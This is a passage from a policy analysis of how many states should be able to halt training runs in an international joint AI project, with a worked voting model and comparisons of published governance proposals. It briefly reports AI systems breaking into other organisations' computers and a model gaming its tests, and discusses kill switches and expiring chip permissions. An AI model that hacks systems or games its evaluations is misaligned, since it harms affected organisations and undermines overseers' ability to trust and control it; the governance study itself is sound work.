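No one seems to know how large a lead would make a halt acceptable. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. The policies imply that a larger lead is always better. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and that they should keep the lead as large as possible to give themselves room to do so.

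A larger lead makes each halt less dangerous, as Amodei hopes, but it also raises the leader's chance of winning alone. Once that chance passes 74%, under Aarne and Petrie's parameter values, the leader stays out of a joint project whatever the halt rule. American export controls that widen the lead could therefore make Washington less worried about pausing but also less interested in sharing a project.

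Fear of losing its lead also gives a leading power reasons both to join and to refuse. If American officials come to think that China has nearly caught up, they should rate their chances alone lower, which favours joining, and expect each halt to do more damage, which favours refusing. Qian argues that such fears come more from misleading claims about China's strengths than from measured capabilities. A drafter should therefore ask what the government believes about the lead, since its decision will depend on that belief even if it does not match the benchmarks.

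### The American government's position

On 8 September 2026 Bessent dismissed a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him and offers two readings of the remark, that Chinese cooperation might change the American position or that it might make no difference.

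Which treaty would work depends on which reading is right. If Bessent's real objection is that China would carry on, a verified ban that includes China would answer it. If he thinks winning is worth far more than sharing, *W* is high and a ban won't persuade the United States to join.

Most of what the administration has said since then fits the second reading better. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). After the summit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Standard's *Trump says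 US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* reports. The next day Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The two governments have still kept talking. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September. At the summit they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese account, also mentions a dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel and a further round in November.

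On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's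 *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him but does not report what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Trump's announcement shows that his opposition to limits is less fixed than his speech the day before suggested. But neither a warning channel nor the military understanding would let one country stop a training run in the other. The channel only passes on information, and the understanding concerns how states use AI, not how they train it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the limited September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thinks cooperation is harder because the American lead is small enough for China to believe it can catch up.

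### The developers' calls to slow down

The companies that would do much of the training are more worried than the administration. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The Center for American Progress also quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist as favouring coordination to slow down as needed. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

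If such warnings persuaded the government that a race carried a 30% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, racing would be worth 0.84 to a power with an 80% chance of winning. That power would have stayed out of the joint project at 10%, but now it would join and accept a *d* of up to 0.16.

These statements fall well short of supporting a halt right, though. Anthropic and OpenAI want coordinated slowing, but neither has asked for a foreign government to have the power to stop its training. Both paused training of new models after their systems broke into other organisations' computers, then largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. They decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. Under a unilateral halt right, another state could force them to stop, and they might need its agreement to resume.

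### China as a rival and as a cautious state

China has reasons to want a halt right for its own protection, although American arguments usually treat it as the member that would abuse one. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party probably believes it can manage its own laboratories and worries more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model under pressure from investors and competitors. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. This is an inference about Beijing's thinking, but it fits Xi's repeated calls to keep AI under human control, including one to Trump in Shenzhen, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

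If China has a 30% chance of winning a race, racing is worth about 0.4 to it, so it should join a project even if it expects halts to remove more than half the value of cooperating. The model probably overstates China's willingness to join, because Aarne and Petrie's figure of 1 for cooperating assumes a very equal agreement. A treaty that kept the present balance of power would keep China in second place, which the Chinese government may value at much less than 1.

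China would also worry about which other countries could halt a run. If an American ally stopped one that was going well for Chinese engineers, Beijing could see it as another export control. It already complains that American chip restrictions are meant to hold back China's development. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened them again, including for chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says stopping this spiral of controls is very important for China.

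Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition" in a post widely read as a statement of Beijing's conditions. This is close to the distinction between a warranted halt and a strategic one. The other condition was that any rules bind American companies as effectively as Chinese ones. An American drafter worried about Chinese stalling would want much the same two assurances from China. But the two governments have not yet agreed on what counts as a genuine threat, and without a definition each would have to judge the motives behind the other's halts.

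## Set the threshold and see who joins

One calculation can combine the estimates for a cautious state, D, and a leading power, E. The project has ten members, and a training run stops if at least *k* of them vote to halt. All the inputs are invented, so a drafter should reuse the method but not the thresholds.

### How the threshold changes the two kinds of halt

Suppose that in any one run, each member has a 5% chance of voting to halt when nothing is wrong. If there is a real danger, each has a 40% chance of recognising it and voting to halt. The members judge independently.

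The chance that exactly *j* of the ten vote to halt is

C(10, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ʲ

where *p* is 0.05 or 0.4 and C(10, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of ten. Adding this up from *j* = *k* to 10 gives the chance that at least *k* vote to halt.

For low thresholds, it is quicker to subtract the chance of too few calls from 1. The chance that nobody calls an unwarranted halt is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so the chance of an unwarranted halt at a threshold of one is 1 − 0.599 = 0.401. The chance that exactly one member calls one is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.315, so the chance of an unwarranted halt at a threshold of two is 0.401 − 0.315 = 0.086. When the danger is real, the chance that all ten members miss it is 0.6¹⁰ = 0.006, so the chance of a halt at a threshold of one is 0.994.

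Raising the threshold from one member to two prevents almost four fifths of the unwarranted halts but only 4% of the warranted ones. False alarms are rare, so two members seldom have one at the same time, whereas a real danger usually alarms several members at once.

### Who joins at each threshold

A rough value of joining is

10 − danger × (1 − chance of a warranted halt) − cost × (chance of an unwarranted halt)

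The 10 is what the project would be worth with no danger and no halts. "Danger" is the loss a state expects if nobody can stop the training, and "cost" is what one unwarranted halt costs it. D puts the danger at 10 and the cost at 2, and its outside option is worth 5. E puts the danger at 3 and the cost at 12, and its outside option is worth 6.5. (On Aarne and Petrie's scale, that is about a 48% chance of winning a race.)

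| Threshold *k* | Chance a warranted halt succeeds | Chance of an unwarranted halt | Value to D | Value to E | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.401 | 9.1 | 5.2 | D only |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.086 | 9.4 | 8.8 | Both |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.012 | 8.3 | 9.4 | Both |
| 4 | 0.618 | 0.001 | 6.2 | 8.8 | Both |
| 5 | 0.367 | almost 0 | 3.7 | 8.1 | E only |
| 7 | 0.055 | almost 0 | 0.5 | 7.2 | E only |

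D joins if the threshold is four or lower, and E joins if it is two or higher, so both join at two, three or four. Both prefer three to four, because E also fears the danger and gets almost no further protection from false alarms above three. They therefore only have to choose between two, which D prefers, and three, which E prefers.

D also does better with a threshold of two than with a threshold of one, because when any single member can halt the project, the other nine members' false alarms harm D more than the extra protection helps it.

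Maggi and Morelli offer a way to check a threshold without estimating how often members make mistakes. In their model, a joint action should go ahead when the share of members in favour is at least

loss to an opponent / (loss to an opponent + gain to a supporter)

If a state that opposes a run loses three times as much from it as a supporter gains, three quarters of the members should have to consent. Among ten members that means eight, so any three could halt the run.

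The table assumes that everyone obeys a halt. If there is a one-in-five chance that the engineers ignore it, the value to D at a threshold of four falls to 4.9, and D refuses to join. Both then join only at a threshold of two or three.

### A rival that always votes to halt

If one of the ten is a rival of E that votes to halt every run, reaching a threshold of *k* takes only *k* − 1 votes from the other nine. The thresholds at which both D and E join therefore rise by one, to between three and five. The range would be the same if the rival were an eleventh member.

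At a threshold of one, the rival alone stops every run. The formula still puts the value to D at 8, which is far too high, because a project that never trains anything is worth very little. The formula subtracts each state's loss from one halt in an otherwise productive project, so it is unreliable when halts become routine.

A drafter who doesn't know whether the project contains a rival can still choose well, because thresholds of three and four work in both cases. More rivals make this harder:

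| Members that always vote to halt | Thresholds at which both D and E join |
|---|---|
| None | 2 to 4 |
| One | 3 to 5 |
| Two | 4 or 5 |
| Three | 5 or 6 |

If three members may be hostile, no threshold is safe both when they are honest and when they are hostile. If the drafter sets it at five and the three turn out to be honest, the value to D is 3.7 and D stays out. If the drafter sets it at three and they turn out to be hostile, together they can halt every run, and E stays out.

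A bloc that votes together for honest reasons does much less damage. If three members always follow the advice of one shared institute, D and E both still join at thresholds of two to four. At a threshold of three, the value to D falls from 8.3 to 7.4 because the three members now contribute one independent judgment instead of three.

### When one refusal leads to another

So far D's decision has not depended on E's. Now suppose that E's refusal takes 6 points off the project's value to D.

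At a threshold of one, which makes halting easiest, E refuses to join. Without E, the project's value to D drops from 9.1 to 3.1, below D's outside option of 5, so D refuses too. D would join only if E's absence reduced that value by less than about 4.1 points, or if D's outside option also got worse. It plausibly would, because a world in which E races alone may be worse for D than one in which E has joined a project without D. If that option fell to 3, D would just about join.

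Refusals can also spread in the other direction. At a threshold of five, D stays out, and E is only 1.6 points better off inside than outside. If E would lose more than that without the researchers and chip components that D and states like it would have brought, E stays out too.

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) describes a similar process among financial institutions that share information. Institutions gain more from taking part when the other participants bring more information. Without the incentive scheme that the paper proposes, the institutions with the best information have the weakest reason to stay. When some leave, the others detect less and leave in turn. The model also has a highest and a lowest self-sustaining level of participation, so the same rules can produce a large group or a small one, depending on what the members expect of each other.

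That can happen in the ten-member project even at a good threshold. At a threshold of three, D wants to join if E does. But if D expects E to refuse, the value to D is only 2.3, so D stays out.

Treaties usually deal with this through a minimum participation rule, under which the treaty takes effect only once enough states have ratified it. D can then sign without much risk, because if E refuses, the treaty never takes effect and D keeps its outside option. *Flexible Integration* (Harstad 2006) cites a count of 297 environmental treaties, only nine of which had no such minimum. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only once the ratifying countries produced at least 55% of the emissions it counted. That made Russia's ratification decisive, so Russia couldn't stay out and still benefit from everyone else's cuts.

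A joint AI project could set its threshold by share of computing power in the same way. About 75% of capacity is in the United States, so any minimum above 25% would require American ratification. If the threshold were only a number of states, nine cautious states could be bound to a project that no leading power had joined.

However, a state whose signature is indispensable can demand concessions for it. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, find that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but in practice would let any one of them hold up the treaty. The EU has moved away from such a requirement. After Britain rejected a fiscal treaty in 2011, the other 26 members negotiated one that could take effect without unanimous ratification. *Moving away from unanimity* (2011) argues for any rule short of unanimity, chiefly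 because such a rule changes how states behave during ratification. For an AI project, the minimum could require E and most of the other states, without specifying which.

States will probably disagree about the minimum as well. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates to climate negotiations. Those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer a large minimum membership, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small group of the biggest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted a minimum low enough for the treaty to start without them. In the model of Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, states may still agree to bind themselves with such a rule, but only some of them join the resulting coalition.

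Other environmental models predict less cooperation. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), countries join one at a time, after seeing who has already joined. When countries can leave without penalty, a coalition can be stable with two of the countries that the model classes as vulnerable, but never with more. That result probably doesn't fully apply to an AI project. Countries outside a climate treaty still get a cooler planet, whereas an AI project can withhold its models from outsiders, which makes staying out less attractive.

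### When members rely on the same evidence

Independent judgement is the least realistic assumption in the calculation. Few states have good evaluators, and the others would probably copy those that do. Suppose all ten members rely on the same evaluation and vote alike in some share of runs, and judge independently in the rest.

| Share of runs with one shared evaluation | Thresholds at which both D and E join | Value to D at a threshold of two |
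|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 to 4 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 2 to 4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 1 to 3 | 6.1 |
| 100% | None | 3.9 |

Once the share passes about 80%, D refuses to join at every threshold. When all ten members rely on one evaluation, there is a 60% chance that they all miss the danger, whatever the threshold.

Surprisingly, E accepts a unilateral halt right in the 60% row. E usually objects to a threshold of one because many separate governments might each make a mistake. Here, shared evidence makes their false alarms coincide, so there are in effect fewer separate governments, and the chance that at least one raises a false alarm falls from 40% to 19%.

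In Maggi and Morelli's model, members with correlated preferences value the organisation more and are more willing to obey a majority. The correlation at issue here is between members' mistakes. An AI project would do best with members that agree about how much risk to accept but test the AI models in different ways, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Unequal votes

Forethought concludes from its survey of international organisations that weighted votes make powerful states easier to recruit and leave weaker ones more open to exploitation. This could happen with a halt rule set as a share of votes.

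Suppose a halt needs 25% of the votes. If each of the ten members has 10%, any three can halt the run. Suppose instead that votes follow investment, as Forethought proposes, and E has 46% while the other nine have 6% each. E can then halt the run alone, but without E it takes five members, because four have only 24%. The value to D falls from 8.3 to 5.5. Most of the remaining protection comes from E's vote. If E would never vote to halt, the value to D is 2.7 and D stays out.

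The 25% threshold stays the same in this example. A cautious state that reads only the halt clause would miss the change, because it comes from the clause on shares. D could ask for each member to have one vote on a halt, even if budget votes are weighted by money.

### When no threshold keeps both states in

E's best result in the main table is 9.4, at a threshold of three. If its outside option is worth more than that, E won't join at any threshold. On Aarne and Petrie's scale, this happens when E's chance of winning alone passes about 69%. If its outside option is worth slightly less, E rejects thresholds that are too low or too high. With an outside option of 8, it joins at thresholds of two to five but refuses at six, because the halt right then gives E itself too little protection.

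Instead of going alone, E could form a smaller project with the members that want to move quickly. In *Club-in-the-club*, Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues study organisations that need unanimity for reform, where the keener members may form an inner club. They find that majority rule is a remedy, and that a supermajority is often enough to prevent the inner club. A unilateral halt right has the same effect as requiring unanimous consent to train, so it could encourage E to build such a club.

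There may also be no workable threshold when neither state has an unusual outside option but the evaluators are bad. Suppose each member recognises a real danger only 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 20% of the time. E then needs a threshold of at least four to be protected enough from false alarms, and D needs one of at most three to be protected enough from the danger.

Better evidence might close that gap, but redrafting the halt clause won't. If the false alarm rate falls from 20% to 15%, both states accept a threshold of three. Members could also share evidence that others have reason to believe. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), point out that when one state reports that a model has gamed its tests, others may suspect a trick to make them overcautious. They propose chips that can produce verifiable records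 of what happened during training. With such records, D's warning would be more likely to persuade two more members.

Giving E a veto over halts also rules out agreement. If every halt needs E's vote, the chance of a warranted halt cannot exceed E's 40% chance of recognising the danger. The project is then worth at most 3.9 to D, whatever the threshold. Giving E a unilateral halt right does not cause this problem. If E can halt alone and the others need three votes, the project is worth 8.5 to D and 8.9 to E.

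### Redo the count when membership grows

For members with identical chances, replace the 10 in the formula with the new number. Real members will differ, so it is better to add them one at a time. Start with no members, when the chance of zero votes is 1. For each new member with a chance *p* of voting to halt, update the chance of every total *j*:

new P(*j*) = (1 − *p*) × old P(*j*) + *p* × old P(*j* − 1)

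After the last member, we add up the chances from *k* upwards. We do this once with each member's false alarm rate and once with its chance of recognising a real danger. Then we recalculate the value for every member, including existing ones, since they can leave.

If the project grows from ten members to twenty and the newcomers judge as well and as independently as the founders, a threshold of two becomes risky. The value to E falls from 8.8 to 6.8, and once the 22nd member joins, E does better outside. Raising the threshold to six keeps it at 30% of members, the same share as three of ten. The value is then 8.7 to D and 9.6 to E, both higher than in the smaller project.

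That works only if the newcomers test the models. Suppose ten states join that have no evaluators and never vote to halt. A 30% threshold now requires six votes from the same ten active members, the chance of a warranted halt drops to 17%, and the value to D falls to 1.7. With newcomers like these, the threshold should stay at three votes. If a treaty fixes only a percentage, each passive state that joins makes it harder to halt, so a government that wants fewer halts has a reason to invite such states.

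It may be easier to begin with a few members and expand. In laboratory experiments by Detemple and Kosfeld (2025, *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*), groups decided whether to set up an institution that could punish members for not contributing. Larger groups were about 45% more likely to fail to set one up, although individual preferences were similar. This was partly because of the voting rule and partly because those who had stayed out grew more reluctant to change their minds.

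Theorists disagree about whether unanimity or majority rule goes with a larger membership. In Maggi and Morelli's model, unanimity tends to go with smaller organisations. An organisation may switch from unanimity to majority rule as new candidates arrive, but it never switches back, because it becomes more valuable and members have more to lose by defying a vote. Renou (2011), in *Group formation and governance*, finds that unanimity may instead lead to larger groups than majority rule. Either rule could therefore produce the larger membership in a joint AI project.

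### Whether E would obey the halt

Maggi and Morelli also provide a test of whether a state will accept being outvoted. It obeys when

gain from disobeying once ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × benefit of membership each time

where δ is how much weight the state gives to the next decision compared with this one. A high δ means that the state is patient and expects the organisation to last.

Here the decisions are training runs. Suppose E saves 12 points by ignoring a halt it considers unwarranted, and the others then expel it. At a threshold of three, membership is worth 2.9 points per run more to E than its outside option, so E obeys only if δ is at least 0.81. At thresholds of two and four, membership is worth less to E, so δ has to be at least 0.84.

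A government that expects a long series of similar runs could easily meet that condition. But suppose E thinks the current run has a one-in-five chance of producing AGI, after which E would no longer need the project. Then δ can't be more than 0.8, and E ignores the halt. E is therefore most likely to disobey in the runs that D most wants to be able to stop.

Raising the threshold a little doesn't solve this in their model, because a state that is still outvoted is just as tempted to disobey. The temptation disappears only when every halt has unanimous support, including E's. Paying outvoted members can help, but members may then vote insincerely to be paid.

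Maggi and Morelli suspect, but haven't worked out, that when some members have better outside options, the best enforceable rule may give those members a veto. In a joint AI project, E might get a veto over halts, and D would then refuse to join. D would need a way to enforce the halt that doesn't depend on E's patience, such as physical control of the machines.

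## Compare who could halt training under existing proposals

Three published proposals would give several governments some control over the computers, so that a halt would not depend on E's willingness to obey. Forethought combines that control with a voting rule, but who can stop a run depends on which of the two is used.

### What the American majority decides

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders would together hold 15%, or just under 2% each on average. Non-founding members could buy another 23%, and the plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies that buy shares get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority.

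Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. In the main text, these include the values and limits that developers train into the AI, the release of its weights and its deployment. A draft treaty in the appendix adds the choice of contractor, the exclusion of would-be members, amendments and enforcement. Neither list includes halting a training run, so a halt appears to be an ordinary decision. If so, the United States could order a halt alone, or block one that every other member wants.

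D might try to get a halt rule into the project's responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards required before training goes further. The draft treaty requires such a policy, which needs two thirds of the votes to pass. But enforcing the project's agreements also takes two thirds, which the other members can't reach without the United States. If a model failed a test that was supposed to trigger a halt, the United States could probably block the vote to enforce the halt. D would be safer with a policy under which training stops after a failed test unless two thirds vote to continue.

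The other founders have more say over deployment. In the main text, deploying a model also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so any four can block it. The draft treaty omits that condition, and the remaining requirement, two thirds of the votes, may not constrain the United States at all. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds. Before anyone except the founders had bought in, it would be 78%. The United States could deploy a model alone in either case, unless the treaty counts unsold and non-voting shares in the total.

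Forethought defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility, arguing that the United States would probably dominate AI otherwise. A cautious state might accept that argument and join for its say over deployment, but it would still have no vote that could stop a dangerous training run.

### Who can use the kill switches

Forethought would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of all the founders can reach. The switches are there in case the United States tries to seize the data centres once the project has built AGI. Forethought does not settle whether one leader can use them alone, and the answer changes who has a halt right:

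- If each leader can shut down every data centre, New Zealand can stop the whole run by itself.
- If leaders can shut down only the machines in their own country, New Zealand can interrupt the run, but engineers can restart it from a saved copy on the American machines.
- If several leaders have to act together, the project has an ordinary halt threshold, and the treaty needs to state the number.

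The difference matters a lot to the United States. Suppose each of the nine founders has the same invented rates as the members of the ten-state project: a 5% chance of calling an unwarranted halt and a 40% chance of recognising a real danger. If each founder can halt training alone, the chance of an unwarranted halt in any run is 37%. E then stays out, because the project is worth 5.5 to it and its outside option is worth 6.5. If two leaders have to act together, the chance falls to 7%, the project's value to E rises to 8.9, and both D and E join.

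Forethought expects the United States to accept the plan partly because it would still control the vast majority of what happens. It would be hard to claim that much control over a project that any of eight foreign leaders could switch off. The treaty could reserve the switches for an attempted seizure, but leaders would still be able to use them for other reasons. The draft treaty has no clause on switches, so a state that signed it as it stands would have no power to halt training beyond whatever it could do to machines on its own soil.

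A second safeguard could make a halt hard to reverse. Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights, if the technology allows, and giving each founder a part, so that unlocking them takes six of the nine founders. If a halted run's saved weights are locked, any four founders can keep it from resuming by refusing to unlock them. Four founders with perhaps 8% of the votes could then block a restart, which they could not do under the voting rule.

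China would get neither safeguard and could not stop the joint training run, though Britain or Japan might be able to. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that Washington would refuse. China could buy at most 23% of the equity and would need the project's approval for any training run of its own above 10²⁷ computing operations.

This removes the strategic halt that American officials would probably fear most, but it also gives China little reason to join. If China gave up frontier training, it could get a share of the profits, limited access to the models, and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate its sovereignty, all without becoming a member. Membership would add some influence, a larger share of the profits if it invested, and the right to buy frontier chips. The chips may be the strongest attraction, given American export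 controls. These terms are much less equal than those assumed in the earlier estimate of China's willingness to join.

### Permission that expires

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would stop by default, without anyone having to use a kill switch. A security processor on each chip would enforce rules about what the chip may run. It would accept new rules only if a group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, had signed them with cryptographic keys. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chip would then lock unless the approvers had signed a new set. Nobody has yet built chips that rival governments would trust to do this. Aarne and Petrie are writing about the world's AI chips, but a joint AI project could use the same method on its own machines.

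Requiring unanimity has opposite effects on the two kinds of decision the approvers make. Suppose one approver will tolerate a 1% risk of disaster from a training run, a second 5% and a third 20%, and new evidence puts the risk of the current run at 10%.

The first two approvers propose a rule that would forbid the run. New rules need all three signatures, and the third approver refuses to sign, so training continues under the old rules. All three would agree to the ban only if the evidence put the risk above 20%. Requiring unanimity for new restrictions therefore favours the most risk-tolerant approver.

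At the end of the three months, the old rules expire. If renewing them also needs all three signatures, the first approver can refuse and every chip locks. It would do so at any risk above 1%, so unanimity for renewal favours the most cautious approver. Requiring fewer signatures moves the decision to somebody else:

| Signatures needed to renew | Training continues if the risk is no more than | Whose tolerance decides |
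|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | The most risk-tolerant approver |
| Two | 5% | The middle approver |
| Three | 1% | The most cautious approver |

Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring unanimity for new rules and something like a majority for renewal, mainly so that no single approver can coerce the others. With three approvers, it would then take two to halt training. But two could also act together against the third, which is a serious worry if the third is the leading power.

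Renewal by a single signature avoids that problem but makes cheating easier. All the approvers might sign stricter rules after a warning, and then one might secretly renew the old rules for some of its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Inspectors could require proof of which rules chips are running, but that wouldn't cover chips a government had reported lost. Another remedy is to keep each government's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting approvals. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that remedy to further research.

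A state with a veto over new rules could discover a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the update that would fix it. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make the arrangement unacceptable to many key states.

They also consider replacing the approvers with a vote in which *k* of *n* votes pass a new rule. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block a rule alone. They give this number as *n* − *k*, but it is *n* − *k* + 1, so a government that negotiated for *n* − *k* votes would have no veto. For example, if seven of ten votes pass a rule, a state with three votes can't stop the other seven from passing it and would need four.

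Small states would probably not be approvers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could share one signature, to give them a reason to cooperate. D would then have to persuade its own bloc before it could halt training, even if renewal had to be unanimous.

When the rules expire, the chips could fall back on a permanent baseline that allows small computations and the use of models already confirmed to be safe. A hospital could then keep using its AI while research stopped. This would make a halt much less disruptive and weaken the bargaining position of anyone who withheld a signature to extract a concession. But Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

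They also see a case for letting any approver stop AI development by withholding its signature, since the technology could affect everyone's survival. This would be easier to accept if the chips used for research were separate from those that run existing models. Even with a baseline, they think major states would probably reject a rule that could keep them from frontier research indefinitely. They seem to consider the length of a halt as important as who can call it.

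### A ban that either superpower can keep in place

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes halting the default. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans members from training frontier models and creates no joint project or shared laboratory. (David Abecassis, the co-author, is not the Adrien Abecassis who co-wrote the blueprint for bridge powers.) The treaty's voting rules are still useful to a drafter, and the proposal names a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the ban.

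The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and a thousandth of the threshold above which Forethought would require members to ask permission. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first check the code. Inspectors from either country could refuse, so either government could stop any of these runs before it began.

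Once a training run has begun, a technical body would monitor it and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. But the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so it seems that either could cancel the pause. A government with doubts should therefore raise them before the inspectors sign off on the run.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits on training at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it, so the more risk-tolerant government would decide whether the stricter limits lasted.

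Other countries would have no vote on the governing council unless it expanded, though the two governments could invite some of them to debate and see sensitive information. A cautious state might accept this, because the treaty would already have stopped the training it wanted the right to halt. A leading power would find this much harder to accept. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

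According to MIRI's *Summary*, a state would also have to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. This protects the cautious states that remain, but it gives a leading power another reason not to sign.

### Plans with no halt rule

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would fund the joint laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions, and the two countries would split the computing power for running them roughly equally. The proposal has no voting rule and no provision for halting training. Goldstein and Salib call AI disarmament a nonstarter because it would mean giving up enormous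 civilian benefits, but they expect a joint laboratory to be more careful than two that are racing.

With only two members, the halt threshold has to be one or two. At the invented rates used above, a threshold of one gives a 64% chance of a halt when the danger is real and a 10% chance when it isn't. A threshold of two lowers those chances to 16% and 0.25%. The two governments could adopt a setting in between only by giving a vote to somebody else, such as a technical body.

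A long halt could also defeat the purpose of the joint laboratory. Goldstein and Salib argue that each government can stop worrying about a secret rival model only while the joint laboratory is the best in the world. If other American and Chinese laboratories kept training during a halt, the joint one could fall behind and the suspicion would return. The halt would therefore have to cover every frontier developer in both countries, but the proposal does not ban training outside the joint laboratory.

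China would probably like these terms better than Forethought's, since it would be an equal partner. Third countries would get no seat.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of bridge powers that would exclude both the United States and China. Their proposal, too, sets no voting rule or halt right. They want members to oversee an appointed leadership that is free to run operations, with "accountability without paralysis". The leadership would then probably decide whether to stop a run, and a worried member would have to go through the oversight body. They also propose a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, so only some governments would have the machines on their own soil.

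This partnership could set a lower halt threshold than an American-led project, because it has no leading power that might leave. The lower threshold would disadvantage members that joined to catch up. The Centre for Future Generations also doesn't rely on a member's power to stop a run in its argument for a European CERN for AI.

If a treaty has no provision for halting training, the engineers will continue until someone with authority over them tells them to stop. In most of these plans, that would be the management. A cautious state should therefore assume that such a plan gives it no right to halt training.

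### Shares instead of a seat

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares. The host government, probably the American one, would have a unilateral halt right because it could use its own law to stop a company from developing more advanced models until the company met safety standards.

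Foreign governments would mainly have shareholders' votes. Bostrom suggests a possible limit of 20% for any one country and different classes of share, some with one vote and some with as many as 1,000. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes. He gives the classes only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely distributed. But a government that looked only at its percentage of the shares could badly overestimate its influence.

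He also describes how foreign governments could jointly stop the data centres. Each of *M* countries would regularly send a message signed with its own cryptographic key. The machines would run only while they received messages from at least *N* countries, so *M* − *N* + 1 countries could stop them by withholding theirs. In one version, any two thirds of the countries could do this. With nine countries, any six could stop the machines, which would need messages from four to keep running.

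This provision is meant to protect investors if the American government tries to seize the company. It would be weak protection against a dangerous model. If each of the nine governments has a 40% chance of recognising the danger, there is only a 10% chance that six or more do. Requiring fewer governments would help, though an absent government would still count as wanting a halt, as it does under unanimous renewal.

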